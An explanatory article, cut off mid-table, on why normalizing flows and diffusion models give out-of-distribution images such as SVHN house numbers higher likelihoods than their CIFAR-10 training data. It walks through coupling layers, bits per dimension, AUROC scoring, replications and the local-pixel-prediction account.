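# Why normalizing flows and diffusion models assign high likelihood to out-of-distribution images, and the high-frequency explanation

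## How flows and diffusion models assign a likelihood to an image

A generative image model is a neural network that learns from a collection of images and then produces new ones of the same kind. Some of these models, including normalizing flows and diffusion models, can also compute the likelihood of any image, even one from another source. The likelihood is the probability density of the model's learned distribution at that image. Flows were for some years the standard tool for estimating image likelihoods, and diffusion models are among the most widely used image generators.

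Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing images that come from a different source than the training data. A classifier trained on photographs of animals and vehicles will also label a picture of a house number, sometimes with high confidence. If a generative model trained on the same photographs gave the house number a low likelihood, the system could decline to answer. In practice, many models give OOD images a higher likelihood than images from the same source as the training data. Researchers have offered several explanations, most of which involve a particular part of the calculation that turns an image into a likelihood.

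### Density and probability

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. The model defines a probability density over that space. Density is probability per unit of volume, much as concentration is grams per litre, and it gives a probability only when integrated over a region. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, stress that the density at a single image cannot be read as a probability. It can even exceed one. For example, a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.1 has a density of 10 throughout that range.

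The probability of a region is roughly its density times its volume, and in high dimensions volumes vary enormously. Shrinking the sides of a 3,072-dimensional cube by a tenth reduces its volume by a factor of about 10^140. A region can therefore have a very high density and still hold almost no probability.

Training by maximum likelihood adjusts the network's parameters to make the average log-density of the training images as high as possible. This amounts to bringing the model's density p close to the unknown density q of the real data, where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance:

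KL = average over real images of [log q(x) − log p(x)]

Only the second term depends on the model. The average is taken over real images of the training kind, so an image of another kind never enters the formula. Its density should be kept low indirectly, because the density must integrate to one over the whole space. If training raises density on the training data, density elsewhere has to fall. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, give this as the reason one might expect low likelihoods on OOD images. Nalisnick and colleagues trace the proposal to reject low-density inputs to Christopher Bishop in 1994. However, the constraint fixes only the total and does not determine the density at any single point.

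Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and a continuous density fitted to them could rise without limit at exactly those values. To prevent this, practitioners add uniform random noise, one grey level wide, to every pixel value before training, a step called dequantization.

### Change of variables and the coupling layer

A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that maps an image x to a latent vector z = f(x) of the same size. The designer chooses a simple density for z, usually a standard Gaussian, and the flow inherits its density on images from that choice:

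log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|

The first part, the latent term, is the Gaussian log-density of the latent vector z. Apart from a constant, it equals minus half the squared length of z, so it is highest when all the latents are zero. The second part, the volume term, is the logarithm of the absolute determinant of the matrix of derivatives, and it measures how much the map stretches space around the image. In one dimension, if z = 2x, the map doubles the length of every interval. The same probability therefore covers half the length in x, and the density is twice as high. If z is a standard Gaussian, its density peaks at about 0.4, and the density of x peaks at about 0.8.

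The latent term and the volume term work against each other. A map that shrank every image towards zero would have a high latent term but a very low volume term. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) interprets the latent term as favouring small latents and the volume term as preventing collapse by keeping nearby images apart.

For an arbitrary network, the determinant would take far too long to compute. *Density estimation using Real NVP* (Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio, 2016) made it fast to compute by using affine coupling layers.

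1. Split the input into two parts, x₁ and x₂.
2. Feed x₁ to an ordinary neural network, which outputs a log-scale s and a shift t for every number in x₂.
3. Leave x₁ as it is, and replace x₂ by y₂ = x₂ · exp(s) + t.
4. Add up all the values of s. The sum is the layer's contribution to the volume term.

The layer is easy to invert. Because x₁ passes through unchanged, the same network can recompute s and t from it, which gives x₂ = (y₂ − t) · exp(−s). This doesn't require inverting the network, so the network can be arbitrarily complex.

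A flow assigns a higher likelihood to an image when it can predict the pixels more accurately from their neighbours. Suppose neighbouring pixels x₁ and x₂ have the values 100 and 104, and the network can predict x₂ from x₁ to within about 4 grey levels. It might then output a scale of 1/4 and a shift of −25, which gives y₂ = 104/4 − 25 = 1, a typical value for a Gaussian latent. This scale changes the volume term by log(1/4), or −1.39. If the network could predict x₂ to within 1 level, it could use a scale of 1, which leaves the volume term unchanged, and for the same y₂ the density at this image would be four times as high.

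A single coupling layer leaves half its input unchanged, so flows stack many of them and shuffle the numbers between layers. The layers' volume terms add. Many of the experiments on OOD likelihoods use a flow called Glow (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018). Each step of Glow rescales the channels (the separate grids of numbers, such as those for red, green and blue), mixes them with a learned matrix, and then applies a coupling layer.

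### Frequency and the multi-scale architecture

Several explanations of the high likelihoods rely on the difference between coarse and fine content in an image. Two neighboring pixels with values 100 and 104 have an average of 102 and a difference of 4. These two numbers keep all the information, because subtracting half the difference from the average gives 100 and adding it gives 104. A pair that straddles an edge, such as 40 and 200, has an average of 120 and a much larger difference, 160. Across a whole image, the averages form a smaller, blurrier copy, which is the coarse content, and the differences hold the fine detail that the blurring removed. Splitting the blurry copy repeatedly in the same way eventually reduces it to the image's overall brightness.

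The differences between neighbouring pixels are an image's high-frequency content, which consists of edges, texture and noise. The averages over large areas are its low-frequency content. In a smooth patch of sky, nearly all the differences are close to zero. Fine differences also make up most of the numbers in an image, because each 2×2 block of pixels gives one average and three differences per colour. A 32×32 colour image therefore splits into 768 averages and 2,304 differences.

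Flows for images usually have a multi-scale architecture, in which the network sets aside part of the latent vector after each block of layers and passes on the rest. Each level of Glow begins with a squeeze, which turns every 2×2 patch of positions into one position with four times as many channels. The version for small colour images has three levels, each with 32 steps after the squeeze, and it sets aside half the numbers after the first and second levels.

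| Level | Array after the squeeze | Latents set aside | Numbers passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16×16×12 | 1,536 | 1,536 |
| 2 | 8×8×24 | 768 | 768 |
| 3 | 4×4×48 | 768 (all that remain) | none |

The three groups again add up to 3,072 latents, and half of them leave at the first level. These shallow-scale latents mostly carry fine detail. At the first level, each position in the array covers only 2 by 2 pixels, and the networks inside the coupling layers take small neighbourhoods of positions as input, so they can most easily use the relation between a pixel and those next to it. The flow has to turn the first group into Gaussian noise at this level, before the later levels process the coarser structure.

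Dinh and colleagues checked what the groups contain by mapping images to latents, replacing the earliest latents with fresh Gaussian draws, and running the flow backwards. They repeated this, replacing more latents each time, until only 6.25% of the originals remained. They concluded that the early latents correspond to "more local, fine-grained features". The latent space as a whole seemed to them to encode graphic properties more than higher-level concepts, and they thought the heavy use of convolution was a likely cause.

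Trained flows tend to behave this way, but the architecture does not require it. Over 32 steps, the small neighbourhoods overlap enough for information to cross the entire array, so a first-level latent could in principle depend on the whole image.

### Datasets and bits per dimension

Six datasets recur in the experiments:

- CIFAR-10: colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, 32×32 pixels.
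- SVHN (Street View House Numbers): colour photographs of digits on houses, 32×32 pixels.
- CelebA: photographs of celebrities' faces, often cropped and shrunk to 32×32 pixels.
- FashionMNIST: grey images of clothing, 28×28 pixels.
- MNIST: grey images of handwritten digits, 28×28 pixels.
- Omniglot: handwritten characters from many alphabets, shrunk to 28×28 pixels in grey.

Experimenters compare likelihoods between colour datasets or between grey ones, but not across the two, because a density over the 3,072 values in a 32×32 colour image cannot be compared directly with a density over the 784 values in a 28×28 grey image.

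Researchers usually report likelihoods in bits per dimension (BPD), the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of pixel values. Lower BPD means higher likelihood. A model that treats all 256 levels of every pixel value as equally probable has a BPD of 8. If a better model gives a 32×32 colour image, which has 3,072 pixel values, a probability of 2^−9,216, the BPD is 9,216/3,072 = 3. The model could then be used to compress the image to about 9,216 bits. Because BPD divides by the number of pixel values, a small difference in BPD can correspond to a large ratio of likelihoods. For an image of this size, a difference of 0.1 BPD is 307 bits, or a factor of 2^307 in likelihood.

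In 2018, Glow reached 3.35 BPD on held-out CIFAR-10 images, compared with 3.49 for Real NVP. Flows have improved since. In 2025, Zhai and colleagues reported 2.99 BPD for their flow TarFlow on 64×64 images from ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection. In the same comparison, Glow had 3.81 and the diffusion-type models had between 3.20 and 3.54. TarFlow replaces coupling layers with transformers, which predict each patch of the image from the patches before it, and it carries the full set of numbers through every block. Its likelihood still consists of a latent term and a volume term.

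### Diffusion models and their two likelihoods

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. In the version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, made popular, a fixed process of 1,000 steps shrinks an image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise each time, until practically nothing of the image remains. One can jump straight to any step t:

x(t) = √a(t) · x + √(1 − a(t)) · ε

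Here ε is standard Gaussian noise, and a(t) falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. At a(t) = 0.25, the noisy image contains the original at half strength, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.87. Each training step picks an image, a random t and a random ε, gives the network the noisy image, and penalises the squared error of its prediction of ε. Image generation starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at every step.

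Ho and colleagues observed that large features appear first in this process and details last. This happens because averaging over many pixels reduces noise. The mean of 64 pixels has only an eighth as much noise as a single pixel, so coarse structure remains visible at noise levels that hide fine detail. The low-noise steps therefore deal with the fine detail.

Computing the likelihood exactly would mean summing over every noisy path that could have led to the image. The variational bound avoids this by comparing the model's denoising distribution at each step with the correct one given the clean image. Both distributions are Gaussian, so their KL divergence has a simple formula. The sum of these divergences, plus a term for the starting noise and a term for the final exact pixel values, is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood.

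On CIFAR-10, the bound was 3.75 BPD for the 2020 model with the best samples. Ho and colleagues split this figure into 1.78 bits for all the steps down to an almost clean image and 1.97 bits for the last correction to the exact pixel values. That last correction averages less than one grey level out of 255, so more than half of the total describes differences too small for a person to see.

The squared-error training is also not quite maximum likelihood, because it gives the low-noise steps less weight than the bound does. Training on the bound itself improved the BPD slightly, to 3.70, but made the samples clearly worse.

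The other likelihood comes from Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*. They treated the noising as a continuous process and showed that a process without any randomness passes through the same distribution at every moment. This is the probability-flow equation:

dx/dt = h(x, t) − ½ g(t)² · s(x, t)

In this equation, h is the steady shrinking of the image and g is the strength of the noise. The score s is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy images, which points in the direction where a noisy image becomes more probable. Multiplying the network's noise prediction by a negative factor gives the score. Solving the equation from an image to the end of the process gives a noise vector of the same size, and solving it backward recovers the image. The log-likelihood is the Gaussian log-density of that noise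 vector plus the total expansion of space along the path, which is estimated with random probes. These two terms correspond to a flow's latent term and volume term, but the volume term is an integral over time instead of a sum over layers. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) therefore classifies the equation as a continuous normalizing flow.

According to the same paper, one trained network defines two distributions, one for the noisy sampler and one for the equation, which would be identical if the learned score were perfect. Only the equation allows an exact likelihood, up to numerical error. For the same 2020 network, Song and colleagues obtained 3.28 BPD with the equation, compared with 3.75 from the bound. They attributed the improvement to computing the likelihood exactly, but the bound applied to whole-number pixels and the equation to pixels with dequantization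 noise, so this difference in the data may explain part of the gap.

Good samples do not guarantee a good likelihood either. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) points out that one type of noising process produced the best CIFAR-10 images of its time but had a worse likelihood than a comparable type (about 3.45 BPD versus about 3.13).

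### Scoring a detector

Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to judge whether likelihood separates two datasets. The curve plots the share of in-distribution images accepted against the share of OOD images wrongly accepted at every possible likelihood threshold. The area equals the chance that a random in-distribution image has a higher likelihood than a random OOD image.

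Suppose three in-distribution images score 9, 6 and 5, and two OOD images score 7 and 2. The in-distribution image scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. A perfect detector reaches 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the OOD image scores higher in most pairs. Negating the score would change an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9, but the detector's builder does not know in advance which OOD images will arrive, and negation would push the AUROC below 0.5 on any dataset where the original score worked.

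## The finding: unfamiliar images score higher than familiar ones

In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues tested whether a generative model gives low likelihood to images unlike its training data. They trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles, then computed the likelihood it assigned to SVHN's images of house numbers. They trained another on FashionMNIST's images of clothing and computed the likelihood it assigned to MNIST's handwritten digits. Their networks were smaller than the original Glow so that each would fit on a single GPU, but still produced good samples and came close to the original's likelihood on CIFAR-10.

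The table gives the average BPD (lower means higher likelihood).

| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Test images from the same dataset | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Test images from another dataset | 2.389 (SVHN) | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| Images with one constant value | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Images of random pixel values | 15.773 | 8.686 |

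Both models gave the unfamiliar dataset a higher likelihood than their own test images, by more than one bit per dimension. For a colour image with 3,072 pixel values, the difference between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is about 3,300 bits, or a factor of 2^3,300 in likelihood. The SVHN images also scored far higher than the CIFAR-10 images the model was trained on, so overfitting can't explain the result. Histograms of the individual likelihoods showed that the whole SVHN distribution had shifted towards higher values, which means a few unusual images didn't distort the averages.

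Constant images scored highest of all (mid-grey for the CIFAR-10 model, black for the FashionMNIST model). Random noise had a very low likelihood, and the CIFAR-10 model's BPD on it was nearly twice the 8 that uniform guessing would give. A detector with a likelihood threshold would therefore correctly reject noise but accept house numbers and plain grey squares as CIFAR-10 images.

A Glow trained on SVHN reached 2.057 BPD on SVHN test images, 0.332 better than a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. This improvement is less than a third of the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 under the CIFAR-10 model, which still assigned higher likelihood to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images.

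### Other datasets and other kinds of model

When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on the faces in CelebA, SVHN images again scored higher than the faces. A Glow trained on ImageNet gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) than to ImageNet's test images. The gap was large for SVHN and modest for the two CIFAR datasets. Real NVP behaved the same way.

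The researchers then tested two models that are not flows. A PixelCNN generates an image one pixel at a time, and the image's likelihood is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to the pixel values. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a code, reconstructs the image from it, and provides a lower bound on the likelihood. Both models gave higher likelihoods to MNIST than to FashionMNIST after training on FashionMNIST, and to SVHN than to CIFAR-10 after training on CIFAR-10. A PixelCNN has no volume term, so the way a flow computes likelihood cannot fully explain the effect.

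In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) independently reported the same result. Their Glow models, which used a standard public implementation, also gave SVHN a much higher likelihood than CIFAR-10. For the greyscale images they used VAEs, which again gave the digits higher likelihoods than the clothing. They noticed that models trained on FashionMNIST tended to give high likelihoods to straight, vertical shapes, such as trousers and the digit 1.

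### The effect runs in one direction

A Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than house numbers, and a Glow trained on MNIST gives FashionMNIST images a lower likelihood than digits. In these cases likelihood separates the two datasets correctly.

In 2024, Kamkari and colleagues tested whether the effect persists when the training and comparison datasets are swapped. They used a flow whose coupling layers pass each number through an adjustable curve, called a spline, where Glow only scales and shifts it. They also trained Glow models, but those produced images with visible artefacts. With likelihood as the score, the spline flow trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.063 against SVHN, and the one trained on FashionMNIST had 0.073 against MNIST. Random guessing gives 0.5, so both flows usually assigned higher likelihood to the unfamiliar images. The CIFAR-10 flow also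 tended to score CelebA images higher, but less consistently, with an AUROC of 0.391. The flow trained on SVHN, however, had an AUROC of 0.987 against CIFAR-10.

The flows trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN rank images from the two datasets in almost the same way, even though their AUROCs are 0.063 and 0.987. A random SVHN image scores above a random CIFAR-10 image in about 94% of pairs under the CIFAR-10 flow and about 99% under the SVHN flow. The AUROCs differ so much because SVHN is the unfamiliar dataset for the first flow and the familiar one for the second. Since changing the training data hardly changed the order, the SVHN flow's high AUROC is weak evidence that likelihood measures familiarity. MNIST and FashionMNIST follow the same pattern, with MNIST images scoring higher in 93% of pairs under one flow and practically all pairs under the other.

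The training data mattered more for faces. A CelebA image scored above a CIFAR-10 image in 61% of pairs under the flow trained on CIFAR-10, but in 92% under the flow trained on CelebA.

For some pairs of datasets, using likelihood to tell them apart worked about as well as chance. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.521 against CIFAR-100 and 0.485 against Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Both datasets resemble CIFAR-10 much more closely than house numbers do, so a low AUROC is less surprising.

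### Ensembles, training time and model size

Nalisnick and colleagues tested whether the high scores on unfamiliar images were a quirk of one trained network. They trained five Glow models from different random starting points and averaged their likelihoods. The result was almost identical to a single model's, and SVHN still scored above the CIFAR-10 training images.

This was a lenient test, because an average of likelihoods depends mostly on the largest one. The average of five likelihoods is at least a fifth of the largest, so the ensemble's log-likelihood can be at most 2.3 bits below that of the highest-scoring model. Averaging could have removed a gap of thousands of bits only if all five models had given SVHN a low likelihood. The gap remained after averaging, but comparing the models individually would better show how consistent it is.

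Choi and colleagues scored each image by its average log-likelihood across five models minus the variance of that log-likelihood, which penalises images to which the models assign very different likelihoods. This score identified SVHN as OOD. They called the success surprising because their analysis of a simple Gaussian example suggested that the score should fail. The result indicates that likelihoods from independently trained models vary more for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, even though each model assigns SVHN too high a likelihood.

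Stopping training early does not prevent the reversal either. Nalisnick and colleagues tracked the BPD of CIFAR-10 and SVHN while Glow was training on CIFAR-10, and SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout.

For a less extreme pair of datasets, longer training made detection worse. Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with immature Models*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested how well its likelihood separated 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from 1,000 photographs of German traffic signs. The AUROC fell from 0.631 after 50 passes through the training data to 0.550 after 250, when training ended. Detection was never good, and it approached guessing as the model improved.

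Better models are not reliably better at detecting OOD images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compares Real NVP flows of various sizes trained on CelebA and finds no strong association between a model's quality and its ability to identify CIFAR-10 images as OOD.

### Replications in 2025 and 2026

Montazeran and Köthe also repeated the original comparisons. Their Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA both assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN images than to test images from the dataset each was trained on.

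*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) contains the most detailed recent replication, using Glow and ResFlow on ten pairs of datasets. ResFlow replaces coupling layers with layers that each add a correction to their input. Limiting how quickly the correction can change keeps each layer invertible. The table compares both models' likelihood AUROCs with those of the 2024 spline flow.

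| Trained on | OOD images | Spline flow, 2024 | ResFlow, 2026 | Glow, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.026 | 0.081 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.146 | 0.016 | 0.129 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.880 | 0.736 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.635 | 0.514 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.921 | 0.582 | 0.741 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.992 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.979 | 1.000 |

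The reversal on SVHN appears in all three flows, including the one without coupling layers, and for both training sets. The flows succeed just as consistently in the opposite direction.

For models trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, the reversal evidently depends on details of the experiment. Kim and Yoon list this pair among the well-known failures of likelihood, but in their own experiments the clothing usually scored above the digits, as a detector requires. They had enlarged the grey images to 32×32 pixels and copied them into three identical colour channels, while the earlier experiments used single-channel 28×28 images. They also used smaller networks for the grey datasets than for the colour ones. Any of these choices could explain the different result.

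The results for CelebA and CIFAR-10 vary as well. Kamkari and colleagues used a version of CelebA cropped closely around the faces, which may account for part of the difference. Results for ImageNet also conflict. In 2018 Glow gave CIFAR-10 a slightly higher likelihood than ImageNet, but a spline flow trained on Tiny ImageNet usually gave Tiny ImageNet images higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images (AUROC 0.805). An explanation of the reversals has to account for SVHN first, and the other reported pairs are not all equally well established.

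All these experiments compute the likelihood of pixel values. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a diffusion model to compute the likelihood of the feature vectors that pre-trained networks extract from images. Likelihood computed this way detected out-of-distribution images about as well as the best existing detectors.

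### A model's own images score low

The likelihood paradox is that a model assigns high likelihood to out-of-distribution images but does not generate them. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 gives images of house numbers a high density, yet its samples look like rough versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, not house numbers.

Kamkari and colleagues found a second puzzle when they computed the likelihood of those samples. In both flows and diffusion models, the generated images almost always scored lower than the OOD images, and often lower than real images from the training distribution.

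The next table compares two AUROCs for each spline flow. The first is the usual one, for real test images against OOD images. The second uses samples generated by the flow instead of the real images.

| Flow trained on | OOD images | Real test images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.014 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.000 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.007 |
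| Omniglot | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.153 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.146 | 0.148 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.970 |

A model can give real images a higher likelihood than its own samples without giving OOD images a higher likelihood than real ones. The flow trained on MNIST shows this most clearly. It almost always scores real digits above clothing images, so it passes the usual test, but it scores the digits it generates below clothing images in more than 99% of pairs.

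The opposite combination seems to occur too. The CelebA flow gives SVHN a higher likelihood than real faces, but its generated faces have about the same AUROC against SVHN as real faces do. Against CIFAR-10, the AUROC is slightly higher for generated faces (0.948) than for real ones (0.921). The SVHN flow shows little of either effect. These comparisons are indirect because each AUROC measures real or generated images against a third dataset, but they suggest that the two effects can occur separately.

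The two effects also have different implications for how well the model fits its data. If a model matched the data distribution perfectly, real and generated images would have the same distribution of likelihoods. The difference between their averages follows from the definition of the KL divergence:

average log p over real images − average log p over generated images = H(p) − H(q) − KL

Here p is the model's density and q is the density of the real data. The entropy H is the average of minus the log-density over a distribution's own samples, and it measures how widely the distribution spreads. The KL divergence is never negative, so if real images score higher on average than generated ones, H(p) must be larger than H(q). The model then spreads its probability more widely than the data does, so the gap in scores is direct evidence that the model fits the data imperfectly.

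The formula does not involve OOD images, so it cannot show that an imperfect fit causes them to score above real ones. A model's density describes its own samples exactly, by construction, yet samples from the CIFAR-10 flow score below SVHN images in nearly 99% of pairs. Kamkari and colleagues argue from this that a poor fit to the training data cannot be the whole cause.

The scores of generated images are also evidence against the idea that models just give high likelihoods to simple images. Images of clothing are more complex than handwritten digits, yet they score higher than the digits that the MNIST flow generates. Simplicity can explain this only if the generated digits contain some complexity that real digits lack and that is not obvious from their overall shape.

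## The local-detail account: what coupling layers learn

The flow trained on CIFAR-10 and the flow trained on SVHN rank images from the two datasets in nearly the same order, so the order probably comes from something both networks learn. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, argue that it comes from predicting pixels from their neighbours. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours in photographs of both frogs and house numbers, so a network that has learned this from frogs can apply it to house numbers. Their own flows also usually gave higher likelihoods to out-of-distribution images. After training on CIFAR-10, Real NVP had an AUROC of 0.060 against SVHN and Glow had 0.055. After training on FashionMNIST, the two had 0.108 and 0.133 against MNIST.

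### What the training objective leaves open

Maximum likelihood training evaluates density only at the training images, so the best possible solution would concentrate all the density on them and leave almost none for test images from the same dataset. Trained flows assign similar likelihoods to training and test images, so they must be far from that solution. At the objective values they do reach, many densities fit the training images equally well but can differ greatly on other images. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that inductive bias determines which of these densities training produces, and therefore which unseen images get high likelihood.

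The paper supports this with a short proof. For any bounded density p, finite training set, finite set of other images, and number c, however large, there is another density that equals p at every training image and is at least c at each of the other images.

1. Draw a small ball around every training image and keep p unchanged inside it. As the balls shrink, the probability inside them goes to zero, so they can be small enough to hold at most half of the total.
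2. Draw balls around the other images, with a combined volume of 1/(2c).
3. Spread the remaining probability evenly over this second group of balls. At least half of the total goes into a volume of 1/(2c), so the density there is at least c.

The density constructed this way would be a terrible model because it is zero at practically every test image, but a sensible model can also give out-of-distribution images a higher likelihood than in-distribution ones. Suppose we mixed one part in a million of a good SVHN model into a good CIFAR-10 model. The log-likelihood of a CIFAR-10 image would fall by about a millionth of a bit, so the training objective would barely change. SVHN images would score at most 20 bits below their score under the SVHN model, which is very little compared with the 3,300 bits that separated the two datasets under Glow. The mixture would therefore give SVHN images a higher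 likelihood than CIFAR-10 images.

To test whether flows can represent the difference between two datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues trained Real NVP to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another. They stopped penalising an image from the second dataset once its log-likelihood fell below a threshold (−100,000 for colour images, which normally score around −5,000 to −10,000). They used three pairs of datasets, CIFAR-10 with SVHN, CIFAR-10 with CelebA, and FashionMNIST with MNIST, and trained one flow in each direction for each pair. All six flows separated the two datasets clearly.

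The separation did not extend to other datasets. A flow trained to accept CIFAR-10 and reject CelebA assigned SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, and one trained to reject SVHN assigned CelebA about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10. More varied negative examples may work better. In an earlier experiment cited by Kirichenko and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a PixelCNN to reject TinyImages, a large, mixed collection, after which CIFAR-10 scored above every other benchmark dataset. A flow therefore has the capacity to reject house numbers, but ordinary training includes no negative examples that would teach it to do so.

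### How accurate prediction raises likelihood

As in the earlier example with pixel values of 100 and 104, a coupling layer gives an image a higher likelihood when it predicts the hidden pixels x₂ more accurately from the visible ones, x₁. Kirichenko and colleagues write the layer in a form that makes the prediction easy to see:

y₂ = (x₂ + t) · exp(s)

Here −t is the network's prediction of x₂, and x₂ + t is the remaining error. A large s raises the volume term but also magnifies the error, which lowers the latent term by half the square of the magnified error. The best scale is one divided by the typical error, which makes y₂ about 1 in size. Halving the typical error then doubles the scale and adds one bit to the log-likelihood for each predicted number.

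In a real flow, later layers transform y₂ again, but the same trade-off applies to them.

The network computes s from x₁ alone, so the scale depends on how predictable the hidden pixels look from their surroundings. If the typical prediction error is 1 grey level in a patch of clear sky and 8 in a patch of fur, each pixel value in the sky contributes 3 bits more to the log-likelihood than one in the fur. An equally smooth wall behind a house number gets the same 3 extra bits per pixel value, even if the training set contained no house numbers. By the same calculation, the gap of 1.08 bits per pixel value between SVHN and CIFAR-10 corresponds to prediction errors about half as large on SVHN as on CIFAR-10.

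The same calculation accounts for the other extremes in the Glow experiments. Any pixel of a constant image perfectly predicts the rest, so plain grey squares scored highest. Random noise is unpredictable and produces large errors. If an error is four times the size expected from the scale, y₂ is 4 instead of 1, and the log-likelihood falls by about 11 bits. Enough such errors can push the BPD above 8, the value for uniform guessing, as happened with Glow.

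If the reversal depends on predictability at this scale, a little noise should undo it. Kim and Yoon added Gaussian noise to SVHN images and scored them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The AUROC rose quickly towards 1 once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01, which is about 2.5 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Noise this weak leaves the digits easy to read. Kim and Yoon attribute the result to the entropy of the images rather than to the network's predictions, so the result is consistent with the local-detail account but does not rule out other explanations.

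Real NVP often uses a checkerboard mask, which hides every second pixel, so each hidden pixel has visible neighbours on all sides. To find the mechanism inside trained flows, Kirichenko and colleagues displayed the outputs of individual layers. They trained a small Real NVP with two checkerboard layers on FashionMNIST, then gave it MNIST digits. The layers predicted the hidden pixels well for both clothing and digits, and s was largest in the background and in large patches of a single colour. The first layers of a Real NVP trained on ImageNet also closely predicted the hidden pixels of CelebA faces.

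Glow has no checkerboard mask, but its squeeze has a similar effect because it puts neighbouring pixels in different channels, and the coupling layer then predicts some channels from the others. For all these flows, the researchers show the predictions as images but do not report the prediction error for each dataset, which would have tested their claim of equal accuracy more directly.

### Edges in the latents

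Kirichenko and colleagues arranged flows' latents in the positions of the pixels they came from and found that the image was still visible, which might not be the case if the flows represented images mainly by their content. In a Real NVP trained on FashionMNIST, the latents of a digit looked noisy, but the digit's edges were recognisable. Part of the noise comes from dequantization, and averaging the latents over 40 rounds of dequantization made the edges clear. The latents of a flow trained on CelebA also preserved the shapes of house numbers.

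They later measured how strongly individual latents respond to each pixel of a clothing image. Most responded only to pixels in their immediate neighbourhood, but latents at the edges of the garment also responded weakly to pixels farther away.

These pictures are weaker evidence than the layer outputs. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper (2020) pointed out that an ordinary classification network with a few small convolutions also keeps features roughly where they were in the image, and that information about content could be spread thinly across all the latents. Another experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues suggests that the latents do contain some information about content. They took the latents of an image under a flow trained on CelebA, replaced those for a 10×10 square in the middle with random Gaussian values, and ran the flow backwards. The surroundings barely changed, and the flow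 filled the square with a face, even when the original image was a house number or a CIFAR-10 photograph. A flow can therefore learn what faces look like and still give house numbers a higher likelihood than faces.

### Information passed between layers

Predicting pixels from their neighbours is one of two mechanisms in the account. To isolate the other, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a three-layer Real NVP on FashionMNIST with horizontal masks. The first layer changes the bottom half of the image using the top half, the second changes the top half using the bottom half, and the third changes the bottom half again. With these masks, most hidden pixels have no visible neighbours.

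The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly and changed it little. The second and third layers predicted their hidden halves almost perfectly, for digits as well as clothing. A network trained on clothing has no way to work out the top half of a 7 from its bottom half, so the researchers concluded that the first layer encoded information about the top half in its small changes to the bottom half, and that the second layer decoded it. The third layer used information left by the second in the same way. They call this coupling layer co-adaptation.

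Such a code can work on out-of-distribution images because it records pixel values and need not involve clothing features such as sleeves or collars. Horizontal masks make the effect easy to see, but flows do not normally use them. Kirichenko and colleagues only hypothesise that co-adaptation also occurs with checkerboard and channel masks, where it would combine with prediction from neighbouring pixels.

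### Other masks and narrower networks

If these two mechanisms cause the reversal, blocking them should weaken it. Kirichenko and colleagues compared three masks in Real NVP flows of the same size, each with eight coupling layers and no squeeze. One of them, called a cycle-mask, divides the image into quadrants, and each layer changes one quadrant using only the previous quadrant. Information about a quadrant has to pass through three layers before a fourth can use it to change that quadrant again, which makes co-adaptation harder.

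| Mask | What it blocks | Trained on FashionMNIST | Trained on CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | Nothing | MNIST scores higher | SVHN scores higher |
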